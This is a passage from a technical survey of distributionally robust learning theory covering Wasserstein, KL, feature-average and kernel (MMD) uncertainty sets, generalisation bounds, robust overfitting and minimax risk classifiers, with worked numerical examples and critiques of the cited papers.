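Only one predictor, h_0, has to meet the condition, because the proof needs the bound on λ only at predictors that minimise a robust risk. These are ĥ around P_n and the best predictor around P. Inflated losses are never negative, so at these predictors λρ^p is at most the smallest robust risk in the class, which h_0 limits. In the two-predictor example, the safe predictor fails the condition because its constant loss of 1 is not 0 at any point z_0. But its robust risk is 1 around any centre, so λ is still at most 1/ρ, or 1,000 at radius 0.001.

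The bound tightens as ρ grows, which matches the falling chance of error in the table. The robust risk being minimised also rises.

### General costs and adversarial training

Image classifiers often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Adversarial training alters each training input in the most harmful way within a distance r_0 and fits the classifier to the result. This amounts to robust learning with a transport cost of zero for moves up to r_0 and infinite cost for longer moves or changed labels. Softer versions use a cost of ψ(t − r_0) for moves of length t > r_0, where ψ is increasing.

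Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove bounds for this whole family of costs. They assume bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the input, costs that are bounded wherever they are finite, and labels that stay fixed. With probability at least 1 − exp(−ε²n/(2M²)), the robust excess risk of an exact minimiser is at most 4D_n + ε, where D_n is an entropy integral divided by √n and does not depend on the size of the uncertainty set.

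The radius drops out because the proof treats all large values of λ together. When λ is large, moving a point farther than r_0 rarely raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the inflated loss is close to the largest loss within r_0. For ψ(t) = t² and losses of slope L, the difference is at most L²/(4λ). With L = 1, the inflated losses for all λ above 25 are within 0.01 of each other, so one function can approximate them all. The proof then needs a grid of λ values only from 0 to 25, whatever the radius. The entropy integral also stops at M.

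For k = 100 parameters, ψ(t) = t², and losses, slopes and costs of at most 1, the formula gives D_n ≤ (24/√n)·(1.5 + √(2k)). The dual multiplier contributes 1.5 and the parameters contribute √(2k) ≈ 14.1. For the hard limit r_0, the multiplier contributes nothing. Birrell and Shen conclude that robust training does not weaken the statistical bounds much, but they compare only upper bounds based on the sup norm. Ordinary learning also has sharper bounds that depend only on the support of P, and the two-predictor example rules out such bounds for robust learning. The constants are still large, and the bound on 4D_n falls below 1 only at about 2.3 million examples.

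### Regression with networks that grow

The bounds so far compare ĥ with the best predictor in its own class. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, also count the error from a class that doesn't contain the target. They fit neural networks whose weights satisfy a norm constraint K, which also caps the network's slope, and compare them with all functions of smoothness s in d inputs (roughly, functions with s bounded derivatives). For Lipschitz losses and responses with light tails, the expected robust excess risk is, up to constants, at most

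(network size term)·log n/√n + K^(−s/(d+1)) + ρK.

A larger K improves the approximation but makes the network more sensitive to shifts. Letting K grow with n at the best rate for small ρ gives

(log n)^(3/2) · n^(−s/(2d+3s)) + ρ · n^((d+1)/(2d+3s)).

With d = 10 and s = 2, the first term falls like n^(−1/13), so halving it takes about 8,000 times as much data, even ignoring the logarithm. For squared loss and balls of order 2 or more, the exponent improves to 2/15, so halving takes about 180 times as much. The best possible rate for ordinary least squares has exponent 2/7, so halving takes about 11 times as much.

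The second term grows with n when the radius is fixed. At ρ = 0.01 it is 0.5 for 10,000 examples and 3.5 for a million. Choosing K to suit the radius stops the growth but leaves an error of order ρ^(s/(d+1+s)), which is about 0.5 here, however large n is. The theorem therefore gives convergence only if the radius shrinks as n grows. In this example, the radius must shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/2) to avoid slowing the rate.

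The term in ρK may come from how the bound is derived more than from the problem itself. Two predictors whose losses differ by at most u at every point have robust risks within u of each other, at any radius. If the networks approximated the target uniformly over every input that shifted data can reach, the approximation step would need no term in ρK. Liu, Jiao and colleagues also study a relaxed problem that fixes the penalty λ instead of the radius. With bounded responses, its excess risk falls at the rate n^(−s/(2d+3s)), up to logarithms, with no term that grows. Fixing λ is common in practice because it makes the problem easier to compute, and Lee and Raginsky suggest trying a grid of values up to L/ρ^(p−1) to recover the fixed-radius problem.

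### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, worst-case loss is low on the training data but high on new data. Leslie Rice and colleagues drew attention to it in 2020 in adversarial training, where accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found the same decline when they trained with Wasserstein balls. They attribute it to sampling error, which a ball sized for attacks does not allow for.

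Their remedy adds a KL allowance. The new set contains every Q for which some Q′ satisfies both W_p(P_n, Q′) ≤ ρ and KL(Q′‖Q) ≤ γ. This has the same form as the smoothed set that gave certificates for continuous data, but here ρ is the size of the attack and γ allows for sampling error. Suppose an attacker can move each new example by up to ρ, and the learner trains with the slightly larger radius ρ + σ. Then the expected loss under attack is at most the worst-case training loss, for every predictor at once, with probability at least

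1 − (4/u)^m · e^(−γn), where u = (σ/(D + 1))^p

and m is the number of balls of radius u needed to cover the data space. The class of predictors can be as rich as one likes.

The guarantee is empty in their own experiments because m is too large. The experiments use the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with γ = 0.1 and p = 1. Even if σ is as large as the attack, 8/255 per pixel, u is about 0.016, and the probability is positive only if about 900 balls cover every possible image. A unit square already needs 1,024 balls of this size. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the condition is practical because CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26, but a 26-dimensional unit cube would need about 10^39 balls.

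The algorithm also departs from the theorem. It attacks each image in a batch, then shifts weight towards the images with the highest losses, within the KL limit. For example, if half the losses are 0 and half are 1, the harder half's weight can rise from 50% to 71% when γ = 0.1. The algorithm puts weight only on the attacked training images, whereas distributions in the theorem's set can also put probability on cases absent from the sample. The computed loss is therefore smaller than the loss the certificate covers, and the experiments test a reweighting rule inspired by the theory.

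The rule reduces the decline. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network, trained for 200 epochs, on CIFAR-10 test images under a standard ten-step attack.

| Training method | Best epoch | Last epoch | Decline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.8 |
| Wasserstein ball | 53.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 |
| KL with Lévy–Prokhorov distance | 51.2% | 47.3% | 3.9 |
| KL with Wasserstein distance | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 |

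The combined set performs best at the last epoch, but a learner who could stop training at the best epoch would do slightly better with the plain Wasserstein ball. On CIFAR-100 the combined set again has the smallest decline from the best epoch to the last, 5.9 points against 7.5 for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 84.8% with adversarial training to 83.3% with the combined set, and to 80.4% when γ is 0.2.

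### Convergence for a combined set

Birrell and Shen study a different combination, in which the worst-case distribution comes from first reweighting the examples and then moving them. A single budget limits both the divergence of the reweighting and the cost of the moves. Unlike a certificate, their theorem bounds the robust excess risk, but it covers only classification with finitely many labels. For smooth enough costs, the error is of order √(log n/n), including when the reweighting is measured by KL divergence.

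That rate is surprising, because learning over a pure KL ball can take a number of examples exponential in 1/ε. A KL ball is hard because bad events can be too rare to appear in the sample. Here any example can be moved to the worst input with the same label at a transport cost of at most some finite B, so examples already in the sample can reach the bad inputs.

For KL, the exponential reappears in the bound on the random error as the constant factor e^B/p_0, where p_0 is less than the probability of the rarest label. If that label has probability 1%, p_0 is 0.5%, B is 1 and losses are at most 1, the factor is about 540. It then takes over 200 million examples to bring that part of the bound down to 0.1 at 95% confidence. Raising the transport cost brings the set closer to a pure KL ball, and at B = 10 the factor is 4.4 million.

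## Sets defined by estimated averages of features

In high dimensions, a Wasserstein ball needs a large radius to contain P. A set defined by estimated averages contains P after a moderate number of examples, whatever the dimension. But it also contains other distributions with the same averages, and the worst of them determines the guarantee.

In classification, one usually builds the features Φ(x, y) from functions of the input, such as a patient's blood pressure, by making one copy of each function per label. The copy equals the function if the example has that label and 0 otherwise, so 50 functions and four labels give m = 200 features. As before, τ contains the sample averages of the features and λ the margins, and the set contains every distribution Q with |E_Q[Φ_i] − τ_i| ≤ λ_i for each feature i.

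### How wide the margins have to be

By Hoeffding's inequality, if feature i takes values in an interval of length d_i, its average over n independent examples misses the true mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²/d_i²). A union bound adds up these probabilities over the m features. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*:

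λ_i = d_i · √(log(2m/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the set then contains P. For 200 features between 0 and 1, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.067. Increasing the number of features to 20,000 widens the margin by only 23%, to 0.082. With 200 features and 100,000 examples, it is 0.0067.

The formula assumes that the learner chose the features before seeing the data. For features chosen using the sample, Mazuelas and colleagues replace the number of features with the Rademacher complexity of the family the features come from. They also give a version based on sample variances, which is narrower for features that vary little. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to boosting, using the simple classifiers that boosting combines as the features.

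*Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) estimates the feature averages from examples pooled across a sequence of related tasks, rather than from a single sample. It also points out that divergence and Wasserstein balls are hard to build when the distribution keeps changing.

### Minimising the error over all rules

A minimax risk classifier is a rule with the smallest worst-case 0–1 loss over such a set. The learner considers every rule, including rules that choose labels at random, instead of fixing a hypothesis class. If rule h gives label y to input x with probability h(y|x), its loss on the example (x, y) is 1 − h(y|x).

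A linear form emerges anyway. Take any list μ of weights, one per feature, and let φ(μ) be the largest value of

(Σ_{y in C} μ·Φ(x, y) − 1)/|C|

over all inputs x and all non-empty sets C of labels. By this definition, the positive parts of μ·Φ(x, y) − φ(μ) add up to at most 1 at every x, so there is a rule with

h(y|x) ≥ μ·Φ(x, y) − φ(μ) for all x and y.

For any Q in the set, the error of this rule satisfies

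E_Q[1 − h(Y|X)] ≤ 1 + φ(μ) − μ·E_Q[Φ] ≤ 1 + φ(μ) − μ·τ + λ·|μ|,

where λ·|μ| is the sum of λ_i|μ_i|. The last step holds because each average under Q is within λ_i of τ_i.

Every choice of μ therefore gives a rule and an upper bound on its worst-case error. The learner picks the μ with the lowest bound. Mazuelas and colleagues use duality to prove, under mild conditions, that this lowest bound equals the smallest worst-case error of any rule, which they call the minimax risk. If the set contains P, this optimal value of the training problem is also an upper bound on the learned rule's error under P.

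The term λ·|μ| is a weighted version of the LASSO's L1 penalty. It sets many weights to exactly zero and penalises most heavily the features whose averages are poorly estimated. The margins determine its size, whereas practitioners usually tune an L1 penalty by cross-validation. The problem is convex, although finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in general.

### One feature, worked through

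Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the label y be the sign of x, so a perfect classifier exists. The learner uses one feature, the product yx, whose true average is 0.5. With the exact average, the learner minimises 1 − μ/2 + φ(μ), where φ(μ) is the larger of |μ| − 1 and −1/2. The minimum is 0.25, at μ = 0.5, and the resulting rule predicts +1 with probability (1 + x)/2.

This rule errs on example (x, y) with probability (1 − yx)/2, so its error is 25% under every distribution in which yx averages 0.5. No rule has a better worst case, because the set contains the distribution in which x is −1 or 1 with equal chance and y equals x 75% of the time. Every rule errs at least 25% of the time under that distribution.

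With 1,000 examples, the 95% margin is 0.086, since yx has a range of 2. If the sample average is 0.5, the certificate is 0.25 + λ/2, or 29.3%. If the margin exceeded the sample average, the best weight would be zero and the certificate would be 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

In practice one would rather use the deterministic rule that predicts the label with the higher probability. In the example, that label is the sign of x, which is never wrong under P. The rule's worst-case error is still 50%, because a distribution in the set can put about half its probability at yx = 1 and the rest where yx is barely negative. In general, the deterministic rule errs at most twice as often as the randomised one, because whenever its label is wrong, the randomised rule gives the right label a probability of at most one half.

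Minimising over the set instead of maximising gives a lower bound on the error and requires solving one more convex problem. For the randomised rule with 1,000 examples, the lower bound is 20.7% and the upper bound is 29.3%. For the deterministic rule, the bounds are 0 and 50% even when the average is known exactly. A lower bound applies only to the rule it was computed for, and here the deterministic rule's error is below the randomised rule's lower bound.

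### The best certificate the features allow

Let R_Φ be the minimax risk when the averages are exact and the margins are zero, and let μ_∞ be the weights that attain it. In the example R_Φ is 0.25. Mazuelas and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(P, h) ≤ minimax risk ≤ R_Φ + 2λ·|μ_∞|.

The left inequality is the certificate. The right one holds because the minimax risk is at most the training objective at μ_∞. That objective exceeds R_Φ by the penalty λ·|μ_∞| plus the effect of the errors in τ, which is also at most λ·|μ_∞|. The gap shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) in any input dimension, but it is proportional to the size of the weights.

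R_Φ can be far above the lowest error any classifier could reach, so this is not a bound on excess risk. More data cannot lower R_Φ, but more features can. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that the error converges to the lowest possible error, for every P, if the learner uses random features from a suitable kernel and lets their number grow polynomially with n. The margins must go to zero slightly more slowly than √(log n/n), and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

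They also cover the case where the set does not contain P. The true error then exceeds the minimax risk by at most the sum of (e_i − λ_i)|μ_i|, where e_i is the actual error in average i and μ holds the learned weights, so the certificate is only slightly wrong when the margins are slightly too narrow. This matters because the published experiments use margins much narrower than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

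### Reported bounds and measured errors

Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez compared bounds with cross-validated error on six small public datasets. Their features indicated whether an input variable was below a threshold.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Measured error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| Haberman | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| Indian liver | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Diabetes | 22% | 26% | 28% |
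| Credit | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Glass | 22% | 36% | 47% |

Every measured error lies between its bounds, and the bounds are close together except on Glass. But a classifier can have tight bounds and still perform poorly. On the Haberman and liver data, the error the method guarantees is no lower than that of always predicting the more common label, which is wrong about 26% and 29% of the time, respectively.

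The bounds also lack a 95% guarantee, because the margins were 0.25/√n, while the formula above gives about 2.1/√n for 200 features between 0 and 1. Later experiments by Mazuelas and colleagues used margins of 0.3 standard errors, which give intervals that contain a single true average only about 24% of the time. The bounds were typically within about 5 percentage points of the error for the randomised rule and 10 for the deterministic one. On all ten datasets, the deterministic rule's error was within one percentage point of that of a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation.

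Mazuelas and colleagues suggest training with narrow margins, which tend to give better classifiers. To get a valid guarantee, they suggest then computing the worst-case error of the resulting classifier over a second set with wider, 95% margins. They report that these guarantees were still informative on two datasets with 1,000 training examples.

Narrow margins are riskiest when features greatly outnumber examples. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2023), in *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions*, used margins of one standard error on 13 datasets, most of them genetic. The minimax risk was below the cross-validated error on four of the 13. On GLIOMA, with 50 samples and 4,434 variables, the minimax risk was 18% and the cross-validated error was 38%, though with so few samples that error is uncertain by about 20 points. Some shortfall is expected, because a learner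 choosing among thousands of features tends to select those that look useful because of sampling error.

All these numbers also depend on an approximation to φ. Its definition takes a maximum over every possible input, but the experiments used just the training inputs, which can only lower the computed bound. Mazuelas and colleagues prove a correction that grows with the number of features. With 1,000 random features, two labels and 1,000 inputs, the correction exceeds 60, while an error rate can't exceed 1. In their tests on two larger datasets, the computed value settled quickly as they added inputs, so the approximation seems much more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

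### Large datasets and many classes

The training problem is a linear program with one constraint for every training input and every non-empty set of labels. With 60,000 images, this means about 61 million constraints for ten classes and about 10^35 for a hundred classes. Stochastic gradient methods, which are usually used for large samples, need an objective that is an average over examples, but this one contains a maximum.

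*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* solves the program with a small subset of constraints and features, adds the ones that the solution violates most, and repeats. Sorting the labels by score is enough to find the most violated constraint for each input, so the time this step takes grows only slightly faster than the number of classes. Training on the MNIST digits took about 42 minutes, against 50 hours for the earlier subgradient method. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method still had a 90% error after 33 hours, no better than guessing, while the new one reached 17% in 70 minutes. The new algorithm solved CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in 27 hours. The gains are smaller for text data with tens of thousands of features or more, where a comparable support vector machine trained 3 to 32 times faster than the new algorithm.

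Larger problems also show how loose the guarantee can be.

| Dataset | Classes | Minimax risk | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 2 | 6% | 4% |
| House16 | 2 | 27% | 26% |
| Cats vs dogs | 2 | 21% | 1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 41% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66% | 55% |

The classifier in this paper always picks the top-scoring label, but the minimax risk bounds the error of the randomised rule. The general bound for the deterministic rule is twice the minimax risk, or 82% on MNIST. For the image datasets, the features are 512 outputs of a neural network, repeated for each class. A classifier using these features labels 95% of the digits correctly, but their averages are still consistent with a distribution on which every rule does badly.

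### When the features are weak

The one-feature example shows that the certificate depends heavily on which averages define the set. The data are the same as before, with y the sign of x. If the only feature is the label y, the set contains every distribution with balanced labels, including those in which the input carries no information about the label. The certificate is then 50%, which is valid but does not improve with more data. With the feature yx, the certificate falls to 25% as the sample grows. With the feature y·sign(x), whose average is exactly 1, the certificate is λ/2, which is 4.3% at 1,000 examples and goes to zero as the sample grows.

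So although the method needs no hypothesis class, the learner still has to know something about the problem to choose the features. A learner who is unsure can add many candidate features, because the margins grow only with the square root of log m, though the weights may grow too. Kernel sets, discussed later, match infinitely many averages at once.

### Fixing the distribution of the inputs

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, shrink the set in another way. They admit only distributions whose inputs follow the empirical distribution of the training inputs, and constrain the averages of products of inputs and labels. The maximum over all inputs in φ then becomes an average over the training inputs. With two labels coded as ±1 and linear weights α, the learner minimises

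(1/n) Σ max{0, (1 − z_i)/2, −z_i} + ε‖α‖_*, with z_i = y_i(α·x_i),

where ε is the margin and ‖·‖_* the dual norm. This is ERM with a penalty and a new loss, which Farnia and Tse call the minimax hinge. The same construction gives logistic regression under log loss and least squares under squared error.

Fixing the input distribution lowers the minimax risk considerably. In the one-feature example, suppose the learner knows that x is uniform on [−1, 1]. P is then the only distribution with an average of exactly 0.5, and the minimax risk is 0 instead of 0.25. If the average is known only to within λ, the worst distribution makes the labels random for small |x|, and the minimax risk is √(λ/2). At 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 6.6%, compared with 25.4% when the input distribution is not fixed.

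A learner has only the training inputs, though, and an uncertainty set that fixes the input distribution to the empirical one never contains a continuous P. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) avoids this by using sets that can contain P, and also extends the approach to other losses. For Farnia and Tse's set, the guarantee has to come from uniform convergence, as it does for ERM.

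They prove such a guarantee for the robust excess risk. For two classes, inputs of length at most 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 9.4/(ε√n). At ε = 0.1 it falls below 1 at about n = 8,900 examples. Mazuelas and colleagues object that the bound does not shrink as n grows if ε is set only to cover sampling error, because ε then falls like 1/√n. The objection is fair when the method is used to protect against sampling error, but a learner who keeps ε fixed to allow for a change in how labels relate to inputs still gets the 1/√n rate.

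In Farnia and Tse's experiments, their classifier had a lower error than a support vector machine on five of six datasets, for example 17% compared with 22% on the Adult census data. In the 2020 comparison by Mazuelas and colleagues, it ranked 3.8 on average among eight methods, behind the minimax risk classifier at 2.7 and a kernel support vector machine at 2.0.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) fixes the input distribution to the true one instead of the empirical one. Its uncertainty set can therefore contain P, and when it does, the minimax risk is again an upper bound on the learned rule's expected loss. The true input distribution is unknown, so a learner needs to approximate it, for instance with a large collection of unlabelled inputs.

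## Bounds that depend on the best predictor, not the whole class

If an uncertainty set contains P, the worst-case risk of any predictor over the set is an upper bound on its risk under P. If the set also shrinks towards P as the sample grows, we can bound the excess risk under P of the predictor that minimises the worst-case risk, and this bound depends on only one member of the hypothesis class, the best predictor under P.

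### The argument

Let h* be the predictor in H with the lowest risk under P, and suppose the set U contains P. Then

R(P, ĥ) ≤ sup over U of R(Q, ĥ), because P is in U,

sup over U of R(Q, ĥ) ≤ sup over U of R(Q, h*), because ĥ has the smallest worst-case risk in H.

So the excess risk of ĥ is at most the largest increase in the risk of h* within the set. Zeng and Lam bound the probability that the excess risk exceeds ε by the probability that U does not contain P, plus the probability, given that U contains P, that the risk of h* can rise by more than ε within U.

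For ERM, the first step leaves the term R(P, ĥ) − R(P_n, ĥ), which the usual proof has to bound over all of H. Here the corresponding term is at most zero for any ĥ, however complicated H is.

Suppose U is a ball of radius ρ around P_n, measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If P is in the ball, every distribution in it is within 2ρ of P. If the risk of h* changes by at most V* per unit of distance, the excess risk is at most 2ρV*.

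### A distance that covers P at the ordinary rate

Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, introduced a distance with a small coverage radius to robust learning. The distance is built from a kernel κ(z, z′), which measures the similarity between two examples. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²)) equals 1 when the examples coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel space consists of weighted sums f(z) = Σ a_i κ(z_i, z) and their limits. The squared norm of f is Σ a_i a_j κ(z_i, z_j) over all pairs, so a single Gaussian term κ(z_i, z) with weight 1 has norm 1.

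The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and Q is the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all f of norm at most 1. It has a closed form,

MMD(P, Q)² = E[κ(X, X′)] + E[κ(Y, Y′)] − 2E[κ(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. Applied to P and P_n, the formula gives an expected squared distance of (E[κ(Z, Z)] − E[κ(Z, Z′)])/n. For the Gaussian kernel this is at most 1/n in any dimension. With high probability, the version that Zeng and Lam use is

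MMD(P, P_n) ≤ K(1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n,

where K² is the largest value of κ(z, z). At 95% confidence the Gaussian radius is 3.45/√n, or 0.034 for 10,000 examples.

By the definition of MMD, a predictor's risks under two distributions differ by at most the norm of its loss times the MMD between them. The excess risk of ĥ is therefore at most 6.9/√n times the norm of the best predictor's loss, which is the only loss in H that has to lie in the kernel space.

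Staib and Jegelka had already shown that the worst-case loss over the ball is at most the average loss plus ρ times the norm of the loss. Applied to a whole class at once, their result gives an error proportional to the largest norm in the class. Zeng and Lam replace this largest norm with the norm of the loss at h*.

### An example in which ERM fails

Zeng and Lam test the method on the loss ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where the learner knows v and picks θ. The data z are uniform on the cube [−B, B]^d, so their mean is zero and the best choice is θ = v, where the loss is 0 for every z.

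ERM picks v minus the sample mean. Its expected excess loss is dB²/(6n), or about 42 for d = 5, B = 100 and n = 200. The robust learner does better because v has worst-case risk 0 over any set, and every other θ has worst-case risk at least ½‖θ − v‖² once the set contains P. In the simulation, the robust learner's excess loss was below 10⁻²⁰, which is zero up to rounding.

In a second run, with B = 1 and n = 50, the excess loss reached that floor by a radius of 0.5 and stayed there up to 1. The theorem's 95% radius for 50 examples is 0.49. The best loss has norm zero, so a larger radius does not weaken the bound. Zeng and Lam point out that bounds based on a variance penalty typically grow with the radius and would not predict that the excess loss stays flat.

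The example is very favourable to robust methods because the best predictor's loss does not depend on the data. The set does not have to contain P, since any distribution in it with mean zero is enough to rule out every θ other than v.

When the best predictor's loss varies, both methods have bounds of order n^(−1/2), so the constants determine which bound is smaller. For N predictors with losses between 0 and 1, the standard ERM bound is 2√(log(2N/δ)/(2n)). If the best predictor's loss has norm 1, the ERM bound is smaller than the kernel bound at 95% confidence for classes of fewer than about 500 million predictors.

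### Wasserstein and chi-squared versions

For a Wasserstein ball of order 1, V* is the steepest slope of the best predictor's loss, and the other predictors' losses may be discontinuous. However, the ball must be large enough to contain P, so the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/d) when d is above 2.

Zeng and Lam's chi-squared result covers data with m possible outcomes. For six outcomes and 95% confidence, the excess risk is at most about 7.7M*/√n, where M* is the largest loss of h*. The constant grows roughly as √m. The theorem applies only when n is at least 10⁶m²/(p³δ²), where p is the probability of the rarest outcome. For a fair die, that is about 3 trillion rolls. This requirement comes from a crude bound on the error of a chi-squared approximation, and it makes the result of little use for moderate samples.

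### Where the complexity went

Zeng and Lam acknowledge that their bound still relies on uniform convergence, "hidden in the distance construction". The radius has to bound the sampling error of every function in an infinite class, the functions in the kernel space with norm at most 1. Multiplying the radius by the norm of the best loss bounds the sampling error of every function with at most that norm. ERM instead needs uniform convergence over the losses in H. If those losses all lie in the kernel space and have at most the norm of the best loss, ERM has the better bound. If H contains losses with very large norms, or losses outside the kernel space, the robust bound can be far better. Enlarging H may still change the robust bound, because it may change which predictor is best.

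The bound can still depend on the dimension d of the data through the norm. If the best loss is a Gaussian bump of height 1 that is √2 times as wide as the Gaussian kernel, its norm is (4/3)^(d/4), which grows exponentially with d.

| Dimension d | Norm of the loss | Excess-risk bound at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 36 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 92 |

The loss never exceeds 1, so the last two bounds are useless. A kernel of exactly the right width would reduce the norm to 1, but to choose it the learner would have to know the shape of the best loss. A bump narrower than the kernel's width divided by √2 is not in the space.

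The argument also works without a worst case. The average loss plus ρ times the norm of the loss is an upper bound on the true risk whenever P is within ρ of P_n. If the learner minimises this sum, the same steps bound the excess risk by 2ρ times the norm of the loss at h*. Zeng and Lam note that their analysis extends to this penalised form of ERM. Much of the gain therefore comes from penalising irregular losses, which worst-case learning does automatically.

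### Losses outside the kernel space

Many common losses are not in the kernel space. On any region with an interior, the Gaussian kernel space contains no polynomial except zero, so it does not contain the squared error of a linear predictor. Staib and Jegelka show that even when the predictor and the target function both lie in the space, their squared difference may not. The squared difference does lie in the space of a Gaussian kernel narrower by a factor of √2, and its norm there is at most the square of the difference's norm in the original space. They use this to recover a standard generalisation bound for Gaussian kernel ridge regression, up to a small constant.

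For other losses, Zeng and Lam approximate the best loss with a function of norm at most R, which adds an approximation error and makes the sampling term proportional to R. For data in the unit cube and a loss with d derivatives (in the Sobolev sense), the approximation error falls as (log R)^(−d/16). The best choice of R gives a rate of (log n)^(−d/16), although the paper inverts the fraction in the exponent when it simplifies the bound. When d = 16, halving this error requires squaring the sample size. They expect faster rates for losses with more structure.

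A loss that is unbounded over the data space causes a different problem, because it makes the empirical robust risk infinite. Moving a fraction ε of the probability to any other point, however distant, changes a distribution by at most ε√2 in Gaussian MMD. The ball of radius 0.034 therefore contains distributions that put about 2.4% of the probability at any chosen point, including points where the loss is arbitrarily large.

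### Computing the worst case

Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive an exact dual for a compact data space and upper semicontinuous losses. The empirical robust risk over the kernel ball is the smallest value of

f_0 + (1/n) Σ f(Z_i) + ρ‖f‖

over constants f_0 and functions f in the kernel space, subject to ℓ(h, z) ≤ f_0 + f(z) for every z in the data space. Choosing f equal to the loss gives Staib and Jegelka's penalty, which is therefore an upper bound on the exact value. The dual also works for losses outside the space, since f only has to lie above the loss.

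The constraint is hard to impose because it applies at every possible example, not just the training examples. In their simulation, Zeng and Lam impose it only at n random points, so the computed value can be too low to serve as a certificate, as with minimax risk classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues also show how the kernel determines what the set protects against. With the linear kernel κ(x, y) = xy, two distributions with the same mean are at distance zero, so the set contains every distribution with the sample's mean, whatever its variance. A second-order polynomial kernel compares only the first two moments, so the set is defined by their estimates. The Gaussian kernel gives a positive distance between any two different distributions. Allowing every bounded function as a test gives total variation distance, under which P_n is as far as possible from any continuous P, so coverage fails.

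### Testing only the losses in the class

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, take the test functions from the learning problem itself. (An integral probability metric is any distance defined, like MMD, by the largest difference in averages over a class of functions.) Their set contains every Q for which

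R(Q, h) ≤ R(P_n, h) + ρ for every h in H,

and whose mean squared length is within a fixed budget. The losses are piecewise linear in the data, as in the newsvendor problem. If a loss adds up separate costs for two products, for example, the set ignores how their demands are correlated, because that correlation does not affect expected cost. A Wasserstein ball limits changes in the correlation too.

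Apart from the budget, coverage of P now means exactly that no predictor's true risk exceeds its average loss on the sample by more than ρ. Fang and colleagues prove this bound with a concentration inequality for one predictor and a cover of the class, so the radius again depends explicitly on the complexity of H. For losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, a single predictor needs a margin of 0.012. If the parameters lie in a unit ball and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of parameter, the radius is 0.073 with 10 parameters and 0.18 with 100. The dimension of the data affects only the constants.

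Fang and colleagues bound the excess risk by the radius plus the margin for a single predictor, h*, but ERM satisfies the same bound. Coverage limits how far ERM's risk can exceed its sample average, and the margin limits how far the sample average of h* can exceed its risk. The robust objective is also within ρ of ERM's. P_n belongs to the set, so every predictor's empirical robust risk lies between its average loss and that average plus ρ. The learner departs from ERM only by favouring predictors whose risk cannot rise by the full ρ without pushing another predictor's risk past its limit. The theorem does not explain the strong out-of-sample results they report for inventory and regression problems.

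The practical advantage is flexibility. The proof needs only an estimate of each predictor's risk and a bound on its error, so the same construction covers several kinds of irregular data:

- For a Markov chain, the random part of the radius grows by √((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)), where λ measures how slowly the chain forgets its state. At λ = 0.5 this is a factor of 1.7.
- For data with missing outcomes, such as loans that a bank refused, each observed case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The margin is inversely proportional to the smallest such chance.
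- For some losses with tails heavier than exponential, the radius still shrinks like n^(−1/2) up to logarithms, unless the required confidence is extremely high.

Fang and colleagues handle outliers by splitting the sample into blocks and using the median of the block averages. They describe this method as keeping the n^(−1/2) rate when a constant fraction of the data is corrupt, but their proposition holds only for failure probabilities that are exponentially small in n. With 10% outliers, that condition forces blocks of a single example and a margin of at least four standard deviations, at any sample size. No estimator could make the error vanish as the sample grows, because if 10% of the observations equal some large value, one cannot tell from the sample alone whether they are outliers or genuine rare events, and the two cases have different means.

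The set has one constraint per predictor, so Fang and colleagues impose the constraints only at M randomly drawn predictors. Dropping the other constraints enlarges the set, so the certificate stays valid, unlike in the kernel dual. The resulting problem is a convex program, and the loss in optimality shrinks like 1/√M, up to logarithmic factors.

### Centring the ball on a fitted model

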